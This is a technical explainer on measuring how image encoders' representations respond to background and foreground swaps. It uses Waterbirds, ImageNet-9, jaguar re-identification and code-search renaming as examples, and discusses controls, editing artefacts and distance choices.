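# Measuring how much a trained network's representations respond to background and foreground changes

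## What the measurement asks

In a neural network that classifies photographs, most of the layers form the encoder, which turns a photograph into a vector, a long list of numbers. A small final layer, the head, turns that vector into a prediction. The vector is called the photograph's representation, or embedding. In ResNet50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 numbers, and a single number need not mean anything on its own. Researchers have long studied what information about a picture these vectors keep and what they drop. Some of them study how much the vector changes when the picture changes in a way that should not matter, which bears directly on whether a classifier will cope with pictures unlike those it learned from.

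Researchers freeze the encoder's weights, so the same picture always gives the same vector, and any difference between two vectors comes from a difference between the pictures. They then change a single factor, an aspect of the input that can vary separately from the rest. The factors here are the foreground object and the background.

### Birds on water and birds on land

The usual test bed is Waterbirds, a dataset of altered photographs. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection along their outlines and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as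 waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. Combining bird type with background type gives four groups.

In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The background is therefore a spurious correlation, because it matches the right answer in most training pictures but doesn't determine what kind of bird is shown. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the group sizes, which range from 3,498 landbirds on land to 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures in these proportions, but wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land.

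Worst-group accuracy exists to expose this. One computes accuracy in each group separately and keeps the lowest figure. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 in the ordinary way, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy 60.0%. (Their test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water; the average weights the groups by their share of the training set, which is why it can look so good.)

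A harder version has no mismatched birds in training. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, call the two versions Waterbirds-95% and Waterbirds-100%. Roder and Schweighofer found that the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet50 fell from 74.9% to 33.4% without the 240 mismatched pictures.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports one trained model's accuracy in all four groups, on 1,000 test pictures. It also reports the accuracy when only the bird or only the background is visible.

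| Group | Training pictures in Waterbirds | Whole picture | Bird only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

With the bird blanked out, the model still gets more than nine in ten of the matched pictures right, but only about a third of the mismatched ones. Blanking out the background instead improves accuracy on the mismatched pictures and reduces it on the matched ones. The outlines came from the model's own preprocessing, so parts of the bird may remain in the background pictures, but the pattern is far too large to be explained by those remnants.

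### Sensitivity, invariance and selectivity

Write x(o, b) for the picture of object o on background b, and f for the frozen encoder, so that f(x(o, b)) is the representation of a particular bird in a particular place. Replacing b with another background b′, while the bird keeps its position and size, is a background swap. The sensitivity of f to the background is the distance

d( f(x(o, b)), f(x(o, b′)) )

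averaged over many birds and many swaps, then divided by a normaliser such as the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. For sensitivity to the foreground, the scene stays and the bird changes. Neither figure means anything until one has stated the distance and the normaliser. Neuroscientists use the word differently: Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call a neural response sensitive to a feature when it carries information about that feature, which is closer to what "readable" means below.

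If the distance is zero for every bird and every pair of backgrounds, f is invariant to the background. Trained encoders rarely meet this condition, so in practice "invariant" means that the vector changes by less than some threshold, which is set by convention.

Perfect invariance is easy to achieve, though. Let f give every photograph the same vector, all zeros. No background swap will ever move it, and no head can do anything with it, because a puffin and a woodpecker now look identical. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, use the constant function to motivate a second requirement. Call two pictures equivalent, I ~ I′, when one is an allowed transformation of the other; here that means the same bird on different backgrounds. Then:

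- f is invariant if I ~ I′ implies f(I) = f(I′);
- f is selective if f(I) = f(I′) implies I ~ I′.

An encoder with both properties gives two pictures the same vector exactly when they show the same bird. The constant encoder has the first property but completely lacks the second.

This formal selectivity is too strict for real encoders in one way and too lax in another. It is too strict because it requires a separate vector for every individual bird, when the Waterbirds task only requires separating waterbirds from landbirds. In practice, selectivity means keeping inputs apart when they differ in content that matters for the task, so a species guide would need finer distinctions. The formal condition is too lax because it only requires the vectors to differ, even if by a millionth of a unit. Anselmi and colleagues mention a stronger condition that controls the ratio between distances in the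 representation and distances between the things represented. A measurement has to use something of that kind, so a background score is hard to interpret without a foreground score.

Whether the background is a nuisance also depends on the task. Zaazou and Thomas retrained encoders to ignore backgrounds and accepted worse scene recognition as a result. That loss is acceptable for identifying birds but not for sorting pictures by landscape.

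### Regular movement, and robustness

A representation can also change predictably when the picture is transformed. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call a representation f equivariant with a transformation g if a single map M satisfies f(gx) ≈ M f(x) for every picture x. M should be simple, for instance linear, because an encoder that loses no information about the picture always has some such map, however complicated. Invariance is the special case in which M leaves f(x) unchanged.

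Distance alone cannot distinguish predictable changes in a representation from erratic ones. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the example of the Sobel filter, an edge detector. Rotating an image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and flips its sign. A measure that doesn't account for the sign flip gives a large error, even though the change is perfectly predictable.

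Rotations have a tidy mathematics because one can undo them. A background swap destroys the old scene, so that mathematics does not carry over directly, but the idea does. The simplest regular response would be a fixed shift v, the same for every bird:

f(x(o, water)) ≈ f(x(o, land)) + v.

Zaazou and Thomas found some evidence for this in CLIP and SigLIP 2, two families of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. They encoded an object, a background and the composite of the two, 300,000 times, and compared the composite's vector with the sum of the other two. For encoders of one common size, the cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, against 0.72 for an encoder trained on ordinary class labels. The fixed shift is at best a useful approximation, because a cosine of 0.91 still leaves an angle of about 24 degrees, and the vectors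 of such models lie in a narrow cone, which raises the cosine between any two of them.

If h is the head, the prediction is h(f(x)), and the system is robust to the background when h(f(x(o, b))) stays correct for every background b. Testing this requires a head and correct labels for the birds, but one can test invariance without either because it is a property of the encoder.

### Moving, being readable and being used

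People who say that a model "relies on" or "encodes" the background may mean any of three things. The first is that the representation changes when the background changes, which one can test by swapping the background and measuring the distance between the two representations. The second is that the background can be read from the representation, which one can test by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell water from land using the frozen vectors. The third is that the prediction depends on the background, which one can test by swapping the background and checking whether the head's output changes.

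A hypothetical encoder that produces only two numbers shows how much the answers can differ. The first number is +10 for a waterbird and −10 for a landbird. The second is +0.1 on water and −0.1 on land. Swapping the background moves the vector by 0.2, while swapping a waterbird for a landbird moves it by 20, so the representation changes very little with the background. Yet the sign of the second number identifies the background every time. If the head uses only the sign of the first number, the prediction does not depend on the background.

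Suppose the encoder stays the same, but the head now takes the sign of the first number plus 200 times the second. A duck on land gets 10 − 20 = −10 and is classified as a landbird. A woodpecker on water gets −10 + 20 = 10 and is classified as a waterbird. This head always classifies by the background, even though the representation and its measured response to changes are the same as before.

It is common to rescale every coordinate to the same spread before fitting a head, so the head does not need a weight as large as 200, which many training procedures would penalise. After rescaling, both numbers are +1 or −1, and in a 100% correlated training set they are equal for every picture. A fit that separates the classes with the smallest possible weights therefore gives them equal weight, which puts every mismatched bird exactly on the decision boundary.

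Large movement can be just as misleading. If the second number is increased to ±50, a background swap moves the vector five times as far as a change of bird, but the head's answers stay the same because it uses only the first number. A vector may also move a lot without indicating the kind of background, if any new scenery, even one lake in place of another, moves it in an unpredictable direction. Same-type controls, which swap one background for another of the same kind, test for this.

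Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that if the encoder is invariant, so is the whole network, whatever the head does. The converse fails, since the whole network can be invariant when neither the encoder nor the head is. They add that the guarantee holds only for exact invariance. In the two-number encoder, 0.2 is small, but a head can amplify it.

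Researchers in other fields also distinguish between information that can be read from a representation and information that is used. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when their main task does not need them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. Pohl and colleagues make the same distinction for brains. A region can carry information about whether an apple is ripe only because activity spills into it from elsewhere, and play no part in the decision to eat the apple. They treat "use" as a causal notion and consider intervention the best evidence for it.

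Swapping a picture's background is an intervention whose effect can be followed to the output. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three frozen encoders on 23,176 composite pictures, using text descriptions of the birds as the head. They tracked the margin, the lead of the originally predicted class over the other. In OpenAI's CLIP, switching between land and water changed the margin 1.67 times as much on average as a control swap between backgrounds of the same type; in SigLIP the ratio was 1.39. The type of background therefore affects the output in these models, but any background change has a sizeable effect, and pasting may introduce artefacts.

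### Why measure the representation at all

Worst-group accuracy is the better test of robustness when there is a finished classifier and labelled pictures from all four groups, and it doesn't require computing distances between vectors. Measuring the representation becomes useful when the classifier is missing or any group lacks labelled pictures.

Training an encoder is expensive, so people often train one, freeze it and fit small heads to it for one task after another. Whoever chooses the encoder may not know what those tasks will be. Zaazou and Thomas used a single vehicle encoder to tell cars from trucks, cars from buses, ships from sailboats and bicycles from motorbikes. Kvinge and colleagues point out that invariance in the encoder can carry over to a new task.

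The measurement also works without labels, because a background swap requires knowing only that two pictures show the same bird, not which bird it is. Invariance can also reduce the number of labels a later task needs. Anselmi and colleagues consider an object k pixels wide that may sit anywhere in a picture p pixels wide, on a uniform background. If the representation removes position, a linear learner needs (p/k)² times fewer examples, which is a factor of 16 for a 56-pixel object in a 224-pixel picture. Real backgrounds vary in more complicated ways than a shift in position, so this example illustrates the kind of reduction but doesn't estimate its size.

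Finally, accuracy depends on the classification head as well as the encoder. Zaazou and Thomas fitted a linear head to the same frozen CLIP encoder twice. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% when the head was trained on Waterbirds-95% and 24.5% when it was trained on Waterbirds-100%. Each test image had the same vector both times, so the 37-point difference comes entirely from the head. A sensitivity score would have been identical in both runs because it measures only the encoder, so the same score is compatible with either accuracy.

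## Making images that differ in one factor

Two outdoor photographs almost never differ in only one respect. A duck on a lake and a duck in a wood are usually two different ducks, in different light and at different distances from the camera. *PUG* (2023), which introduces a family of computer-rendered test images, points out this problem in NICO++, a collection of real photographs sorted by setting. Each photograph there has its own object and background, so when a classifier mislabels one, either could be the cause. Researchers therefore make their own image pairs, usually by editing. Editing leaves traces, and an encoder may respond to them as strongly as to the new background.

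| Method | What stays fixed | What changes by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cut out the object and paste it onto a new background | The object's pixels, position and size | Seams, a fringe of the old background, mismatched lighting and perspective, unnatural pairings |
| Remove the object and let a generative model fill the hole (inpainting) | The rest of the picture | Invented content, which may hint at the missing object |
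| Blank out a masked region or add noise to it | Everything outside the mask | An unnatural fill, with the outline often still visible |
| Render a three-dimensional scene | The object's shape, its pose and the camera | The whole picture looks less like a photograph |

### Editing and rendering

Waterbirds is a cut-and-paste dataset. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) used the same technique to test object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around the objects in a picture. They corrected each fault at the join separately. A cut-out always includes a thin fringe of its old background, so they shaved one pixel off the edge. They then softened the edge over about two pixels, because a hard cut looks unlike anything a camera produces. An object from a sunny scene looks too bright in a dark one, so they scaled its brightness towards that of the new background,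 by at most 15%. Finally, they blurred the object very slightly.

Brightness matching alters the object by a different amount on each background, so the object's pixels are no longer the same in both pictures. Without it, the object's lighting doesn't match the background. The team reran the test with five settings, from a raw paste to aggressive smoothing. The pattern of results stayed the same, but the size of the effect varied with the setting. A single sensitivity figure from composites therefore depends partly on how the images were edited.

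A background swap should also keep the object's position and size fixed. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects within their own scenes, five detectors missed 106% more of them on average. A swap that also rescales the object would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of background.

Unnatural pairings are harder to remove, because a swap exists to produce new combinations. The same benchmark at least grades them. For an object class o and a kind of place p, it computes

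NPMI(o, p) = log[ P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p)) ] / (−log P(o, p)),

where the probabilities are shares of pictures in a large scene collection. The score runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (together as often as chance predicts) to 1. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens. After a swap, the share of objects for which the detectors proposed any overlapping box fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of pairings, by 3.6% in the middle fifth and by 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. One might put the first figure down to bad pasting, but unedited photographs gave a weaker version of the same curve. There the detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth than in the middle one, and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible. So the familiarity of a pairing matters by itself, and a study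 that swaps only into bizarre settings measures bizarreness along with background.

Inpainting avoids the seam, but another trained model then generates part of the picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, decided against it for this reason when they made pictures without their objects. An inpainting model may have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would restore the content that the edit was meant to remove. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues instead filled the hole with copies of a strip of the existing background, which adds no new content but leaves an unnatural repeated pattern. Generative models can also fail to follow part of their instructions, as *PUG* notes, so someone has to check the output.

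Blanking and noise are the easiest edits to make, and a well-known foreground-sensitivity score on the RIVAL10 dataset uses noise inside a mask. The measured response to removing a background depends on what replaces it, so a study has to state which fill it used. When Zlotnikov and colleagues kept the objects and replaced everything else with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise, none of which contains scenery, missed objects rose by 13%, 20% and 32% respectively.

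Rendering gives the most control. PUG: Animals, one of the *PUG* datasets, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for 215,040 images in total. A game engine rendered each in about a second. If a classifier recognises an elephant on the road but not the same elephant in the museum, only the background can explain the difference. A renderer can keep the elephant's solid shape and let the scene light it, so its pixels change as they would in life, whereas a composite keeps the object's original pixels and gets the light wrong.

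Because the design is complete, one can also make the same change of background for every animal and compare the results. For animal i and a change from background k to background l, *PUG* takes the difference between the two vectors,

vᵢ = f(x(i, l)) − f(x(i, k)),

and computes the cosine similarity between vᵢ and vⱼ for pairs of animals. High values mean that the representation shifts the same way whichever animal is present, which is equivariance in the sense of a fixed shift. Collections of ordinary photographs rarely permit this calculation. The weakness is realism: a result on rendered animals may not carry over to photographs, and a careful study would repeat at least part of the test on composites.

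### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

An editing trace does little harm if it appears equally on both sides of a comparison. Xiao and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2020, for the classifiers of that time. They sorted pictures from ImageNet, the standard image-classification collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, and named the result ImageNet-9. They cut out each object with an automatic segmentation program and made two edited versions of the test set. In Mixed-Same, the object lands on a background from another picture of its own class, so a dog stays in a typical dog setting. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have rough edges and small remnants of the original scene. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

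background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

A ResNet50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Comparing the originals directly with Mixed-Rand, which uses random backgrounds, gives a loss of 19.9 points. Of these, 13.9 are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the class, so they come from the cutting and pasting and from the loss of the object's original scene. The remaining 6.0 points can be attributed to the class of the background. This gap was 14.3 points when the same architecture was trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Across all the networks in the study, it ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

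The control should show an accuracy difference of about zero when a network has not learned to use the background. A network trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background carries no information about the class, scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand.

### The same-type control

Sahoo and colleagues applied the idea to single pictures. They made four composites for each of the 5,794 birds in the Waterbirds test set (23,176 in all), keeping the bird's pixels, position and scale the same but changing the background. They measured the mean absolute change in the margin when the background switched between land and water, then divided it by the mean absolute change when the new background was of the same type. A ratio of 1 would mean that switching the type changes the margin no more, on average, than using a new background of the same type.

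| Encoder | Ratio | 95% interval | Lower end reaches 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 | Yes |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 | Yes |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 | No |

LAION CLIP has the same design as OpenAI's model but was trained on a public collection of captioned pictures. The table shows results for captions that name the 200 bird species; with the plain captions "waterbird" and "landbird", all three encoders met the criterion. The criterion of 1.5 is a convention for how large the effect must be. SigLIP's interval lies well above 1, so background type does affect its output, but by less than the criterion requires.

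These ratios describe the classification margin, not distances between embeddings. The plain two-caption version shows the relation. Each class has a caption vector, p₁ or p₂, and the model scores a picture by the similarity between its embedding and each caption, times a constant γ. When a swap turns picture x into x′, the margin changes by

γ (f(x′) − f(x)) · (p₁ − p₂).

The margin therefore measures only movement along the line between the two captions. The choice of quantity also affects the ratio. For the same pictures and encoders, Sahoo and colleagues found ratios of 1.04 to 1.09 for the average of the two class scores, compared with 1.39 to 1.93 for the margin. Neither set of ratios can be calculated from the other, and they don't determine the ratio for the whole embedding.

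### The same control for embeddings

To apply the control to embeddings, one measures the distance between vectors in place of the change in margin. Squared straight-line distance makes the logic easiest to follow, though other distances are possible. Take one bird and paste it onto backgrounds drawn at random. On land its vectors have an average, μ_L, and scatter around it with variance σ_L², the mean squared distance from that average. On water the corresponding quantities are μ_W and σ_W². The expected squared distances are then:

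- land to land: 2σ_L²
- water to water: 2σ_W²
- land to water: σ_L² + σ_W² + ‖μ_L − μ_W‖²

Averaging the two controls gives σ_L² + σ_W². Subtracting this average from the land-to-water figure leaves ‖μ_L − μ_W‖², the squared distance between the bird's average position on land and its average position on water. This distance measures the effect of background type, excluding the variation that any change of scene produces.

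The algebra also shows why the controls must come from both sides. Suppose that land and water have the same average, so that type has no effect, but forests vary a lot (σ_L² = 9) and open water hardly varies (σ_W² = 1). A land-to-water swap then moves the vector by 10 in squared distance. Dividing by the water-to-water control of 2 gives a ratio of 5, which looks like a strong effect. But the land-to-land control is 18, so the two controls average 10 and the correct ratio is 1.

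A ratio near 1 also needs checking, because noisy scenery can produce it. If the two averages are 10 apart in squared distance, the ratio is 2 when the controls average 10 but only 1.1 when they average 100. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio prevents this confusion.

The subtraction removes only some of the effect of editing traces. If a trace varies at random from one composite to the next, it adds to the scatter on both sides and is subtracted out. But an effect remains if the trace is more visible on some types of background than on others. For example, a gull cut from a photograph taken at sea keeps a bluish fringe, which disappears against another stretch of sea but stands out against bamboo. This shifts μ_L away from μ_W even in an encoder that does not respond to scenery. ImageNet-9 has the same weakness, since a background of the same class probably hides the fringe better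 than a random one. A direct test is to clean the edges more thoroughly and check whether the difference shrinks.

### When the outline leaks

Some studies remove the object to test what the encoder can do with the background alone. Painting the object's pixels black leaves a silhouette that can help identify the object. On ImageNet-9, a ResNet50 trained on a large set of images from the nine classes identified the class correctly in 55.8% of pictures with a black object-shaped hole, but in only 34.0% when a black rectangle covered the object. The rectangle also hides some extra background, which may explain part of the difference, and its size still hints at the size of the object.

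Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured this leak in a task where it matters a great deal. Conservationists identify individual jaguars by the rosettes on their coats, and an encoder can help by ranking photographs according to how similar their vectors are. If several photographs of one jaguar show the same riverbank, the encoder can group them by the riverbank. The team had 371 test photographs, with an automatically drawn mask around each jaguar. They scored each ranking by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when other photographs of the same jaguar come near the top, and gave every individual equal weight. Their ratio is

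BG/FG = mAP with the background only / mAP with the jaguar only.

A ratio of 1 means that the background identifies the animal as well as its coat does. For the numerator, an inpainting model replaced the jaguar with vegetation and was instructed not to add animals. The fill covered the convex hull of the mask, the shape a rubber band would take around the jaguar, to hide the exact outline. For comparison, the team also computed the ratio with the jaguar blacked out.

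| Frozen encoder | Main training | BG/FG, inpainted | BG/FG, blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | Wildlife identification | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| C-RADIO-v4 | Imitation of several other encoders | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| DINOv3-ConvNeXt, pooled | Unlabelled pictures | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet classes | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| I-JEPA | Unlabelled pictures | 1.17 | 1.27 |

Of the 16 entries in the full list, 12 have a ratio of 1 or more with the jaguar blacked out, but only three do with inpainting: EfficientNetV2-M, I-JEPA and meFeM-B, a network for matching faces. The blacked-out images alone would therefore suggest that most encoders identify jaguars at least as well from the background as from the coat. (The paper's text gives the inpainting result as 3 of 14 models. The list has 16 entries because it includes two models twice, with different ways of condensing their output into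 one vector.) The ratio is higher with blacking out than with inpainting in 14 of the 16 entries.

Over a larger set of 102 models, most of them further trained on jaguars, the mean ratio was 0.40 with inpainting and 0.50 with blacking out. The two methods ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.96). Blacking out is therefore good enough for picking the least background-dependent encoder from a list, but not for concluding that the background affects the representations more than the coat does.

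An inpainted picture should contain no silhouette, but this needs to be checked. The inpainted ratio correlates strongly (0.91) with a ratio based on the bare silhouette, so some of the outline may survive the filling. However, the two ratios share a denominator, which produces correlation even if no outline survives. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues generated three fills per picture with different random seeds to see whether the ratio depends on what the inpainting model draws.

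The ratio can also fall because its denominator rises. Further training on jaguar cut-outs lowered MiewID-MSv2's ratio from 0.52 to 0.31, almost entirely because the jaguar-only score rose from 0.292 to 0.472. The mAP from the background alone hardly changed, going from 0.151 to 0.148, so the encoder could still identify jaguars from the background about as well as before. A ratio like this should therefore be reported with both of its parts.

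### Counting birds, not pictures

Chance variation still matters with 23,176 composites, because the four composites of each bird share the same pixels in the middle. If a bird's pose makes the encoder unusually responsive to its surroundings, the measured response will be high in all four. A formula that treats them as independent observations therefore gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. For groups of m pictures whose values have a correlation of r within the group, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be if the values were independent. With four pictures and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide.

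Sahoo and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping over birds. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats the process many times. They used 2,000 rounds and took the middle 95% of the recomputed results as the interval. For the swaps, each draw picks a bird and includes all of its composites, which preserves the dependence between them.

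The right unit for computing a confidence interval is the largest thing that several pictures share. In the jaguar data this is the individual animal, because many photographs may show the same one. The data include only 31 jaguars, so an interval computed this way will be much wider than one that treats the 371 photographs as independent.

If thousands of bird images share thirty backgrounds, a few unusual backgrounds may drive the result. A confidence interval computed by resampling only the birds misses this uncertainty because it treats the backgrounds as fixed. Xiao and colleagues found individual insect backgrounds that led a ResNet50 to classify up to 52% of objects from other classes as insects. Resampling the backgrounds as well as the birds includes this uncertainty in the interval, but the result still applies only to backgrounds like those in the pool.

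### A short procedure

For a land-and-water test of a frozen encoder, the following steps combine these precautions.

1. Cut out the objects and look at the masks. Discard cut-outs that include a good deal of the old scene or miss part of the object. Xiao and colleagues did this by hand for their test set.
2. Collect many backgrounds of each type and remove any that contain objects. A lake with ducks already on it would spoil the comparison. Zlotnikov and colleagues screened theirs for detectable objects.
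3. For each bird, draw two land and two water backgrounds at random. This gives one land-to-land pair, one water-to-water pair and four land-to-water pairs. Note how natural each pairing is, so that the results can be split by it later.
4. Paste the bird at the same place and size in all four pictures, with the same edge treatment. Never compare an untouched photograph with a composite.
5. Match the size of the edit. A fixed mask ensures that every swap replaces the same number of pixels, but a lake and a forest also differ more in colour and brightness than two lakes do. Measure the average pixel difference for every pair and repeat the analysis on swaps and controls with similar differences. Keep the unmatched result as well, because colour is part of what makes a lake a lake.
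6. Encode the pictures, compute the type-swap and control distances, and report their ratio and their difference with intervals from resampling birds. If a threshold such as 1.5 is to decide the matter, fix it beforehand.
7. Repeat with another edge treatment, or another random seed if the method involves inpainting. A result that depends on this choice is partly a result about the editing.

The test for sensitivity to the foreground keeps the background and replaces the bird with one of the other class. The control replaces it with a different bird of the same class as the original.

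### Renamed identifiers in code search

The same reasoning applies to encoders for other kinds of input. In code search, a programmer describes a function in ordinary language. An encoder turns the description and every candidate function into vectors, and the candidates nearest to the description are listed first. Programmers can freely choose the names of functions, variables and types, and renaming them consistently doesn't change what the program does, much as a new background doesn't change the bird.

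*CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,245 C and C++ functions with matching descriptions. One version replaced the names with neutral placeholders such as func_a and var_b, and another used random names. The table shows how often the right function came first for the 469 functions that use custom data types.

| Encoder | Original names | Neutral names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
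| Voyage-code-3 | 85.9% | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| Nomic-emb-code | 86.1% | 54.8% | 34.8% |
| OASIS | 81.0% | 56.5% | 46.6% |
| OpenAI-text-embedding-large | 71.9% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| CodeT5+ | 35.8% | 10.7% | 6.5% |

The neutral names still carry some information, since the prefix in func_a marks a function and the one in var_b marks a variable. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why neutral names usually reduce performance less than random names do. Voyage-code-3 was an exception on long functions that include their helper functions, where it did slightly better with random names (50.5%) than with neutral ones (48.4%).

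The drop is large, but none of the benchmark's settings is a same-type control, which would replace each informative name with another informative one, such as "count" with "total". Without that control, it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the missing meaning and how much from the strangeness of code full of placeholders.

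## Turning a change of representation into a score

Encoding a pair of pictures gives two vectors, and a study produces thousands of these pairs. To turn them into a single score, researchers choose which layer to take the vectors from, how to measure the distance between them, what to divide by, and how to average over pairs. Published scores differ in all four choices, so the same encoder can receive very different values.

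Two invented encoders make the differences easy to check by hand. Encoder A turns every picture into two numbers. The first is +3 for a waterbird and −3 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, so the four combinations of bird and background map to (±3, ±1). Encoder B gives the same two numbers divided by 10.

### Which layer

A change that moves the vector a long way at one layer may hardly move it at another. *ResVision* (2026), a paper on resizing pictures for visual reasoning, includes a test that shifts a striped pattern by half a period, which swaps light and dark but leaves the stripes' width and contrast the same. The test measures cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. With two cycles of the pattern per 32 pixels, the distance was 1.42 at the patch projection,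 the early step that turns small squares of the picture into vectors, and 0.069 at the encoder's final output, about a twentieth as large. With narrower stripes, at four cycles per 32 pixels, the distance fell from 1.63 at the patch projection to 0.047 at the final output.

For robustness, the most important layer to measure is the one that feeds the head, because a change that disappears before that layer cannot affect the prediction. Measurements at earlier layers help to show where in the network an invariance arises. A study has to specify the exact vector it used, because "the final layer" can be ambiguous. CLIP, for example, has one vector before its last projection and another after it, and users often rescale the projected vector to length one.

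Raw distances from different layers are not comparable. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) rotated small photographs and mapped how much every unit of a ResNet varied. The scale of the variation differed so much between units and layers that the researchers could not interpret the raw values.

### Which distance

The two common choices are Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two vectors, and cosine distance, which depends only on their directions:

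- Euclidean distance: ‖u − v‖ = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )
- cosine distance: 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If all vectors have length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both rank pairs the same way. Otherwise they can disagree, for instance when a new background makes a vector longer without changing its direction. The network's head can guide the choice between them. CLIP compares the directions of image and caption vectors, so cosine distance suits it, while an ordinary linear head also responds to length.

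Encoder A's four pictures form six pairs, two for each kind of change.

| Change of picture | Euclidean, A | Euclidean, B | Cosine, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bird only | 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Both | 6.32 | 0.632 | 2 |
| Average of all six pairs | 4.77 | 0.477 | 1.33 |
| Background only, divided by the average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Encoder A scores 0.42 by Euclidean distance but 0.15 by cosine distance. All of its vectors have the same length, so cosine distance is proportional to squared Euclidean distance, and squaring makes a small shift look even smaller. With a threshold of 0.2, A would count as invariant by cosine distance but not by Euclidean distance.

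Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it rises when the numbers in both vectors share a large common offset. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) examined how this distorts comparisons between layers. The study rotated pictures by 90 degrees and compared a ResNet-44's activity before and after, block by block. The cosine scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the block's average activity. When the study instead scored similarity with Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean from each set of activations before comparing them, the scores' correlation with average activity fell to 0.11.

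### A few coordinates can decide the result

Cosine similarity is a sum in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so we can calculate each coordinate's share of the total. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for four language models that represent each word by 768 numbers. In the later layers, between one and five coordinates dominated the sum. In the eleventh layer of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average similarity between random words. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08.

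A large constant coordinate can greatly shrink the raw cosine distance but has little effect on the normalised score. Suppose encoder A had a third coordinate that was always 30. The cosine distance for a background swap would drop from 0.2 to 0.0022, which looks like near-perfect invariance. But the distances between all other pairs would shrink by the same factor, so the normalised score would stay at 0.15.

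A dominant coordinate is a more serious problem when it varies. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer and recomputed the similarities. The new values explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones, so that coordinate had largely determined which words counted as similar. When they set coordinates to zero one at a time, the ones that dominated the similarities did not dominate the model's predictions. A background score from such a model could therefore mostly reflect a few coordinates that have little influence on its output.

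Their remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a reference set and dividing by its standard deviation. In their tests, this brought the similarities closer to human judgements of which words are alike. Standardising turns encoder A's vectors into (±1, ±1), which raises the Euclidean score from 0.42 to 0.88 because the small background coordinate now counts as much as the bird coordinate. The score of 0.88 is more relevant if the head's designer will rescale the coordinates before fitting it, and 0.42 if the head will use the vectors as they are.

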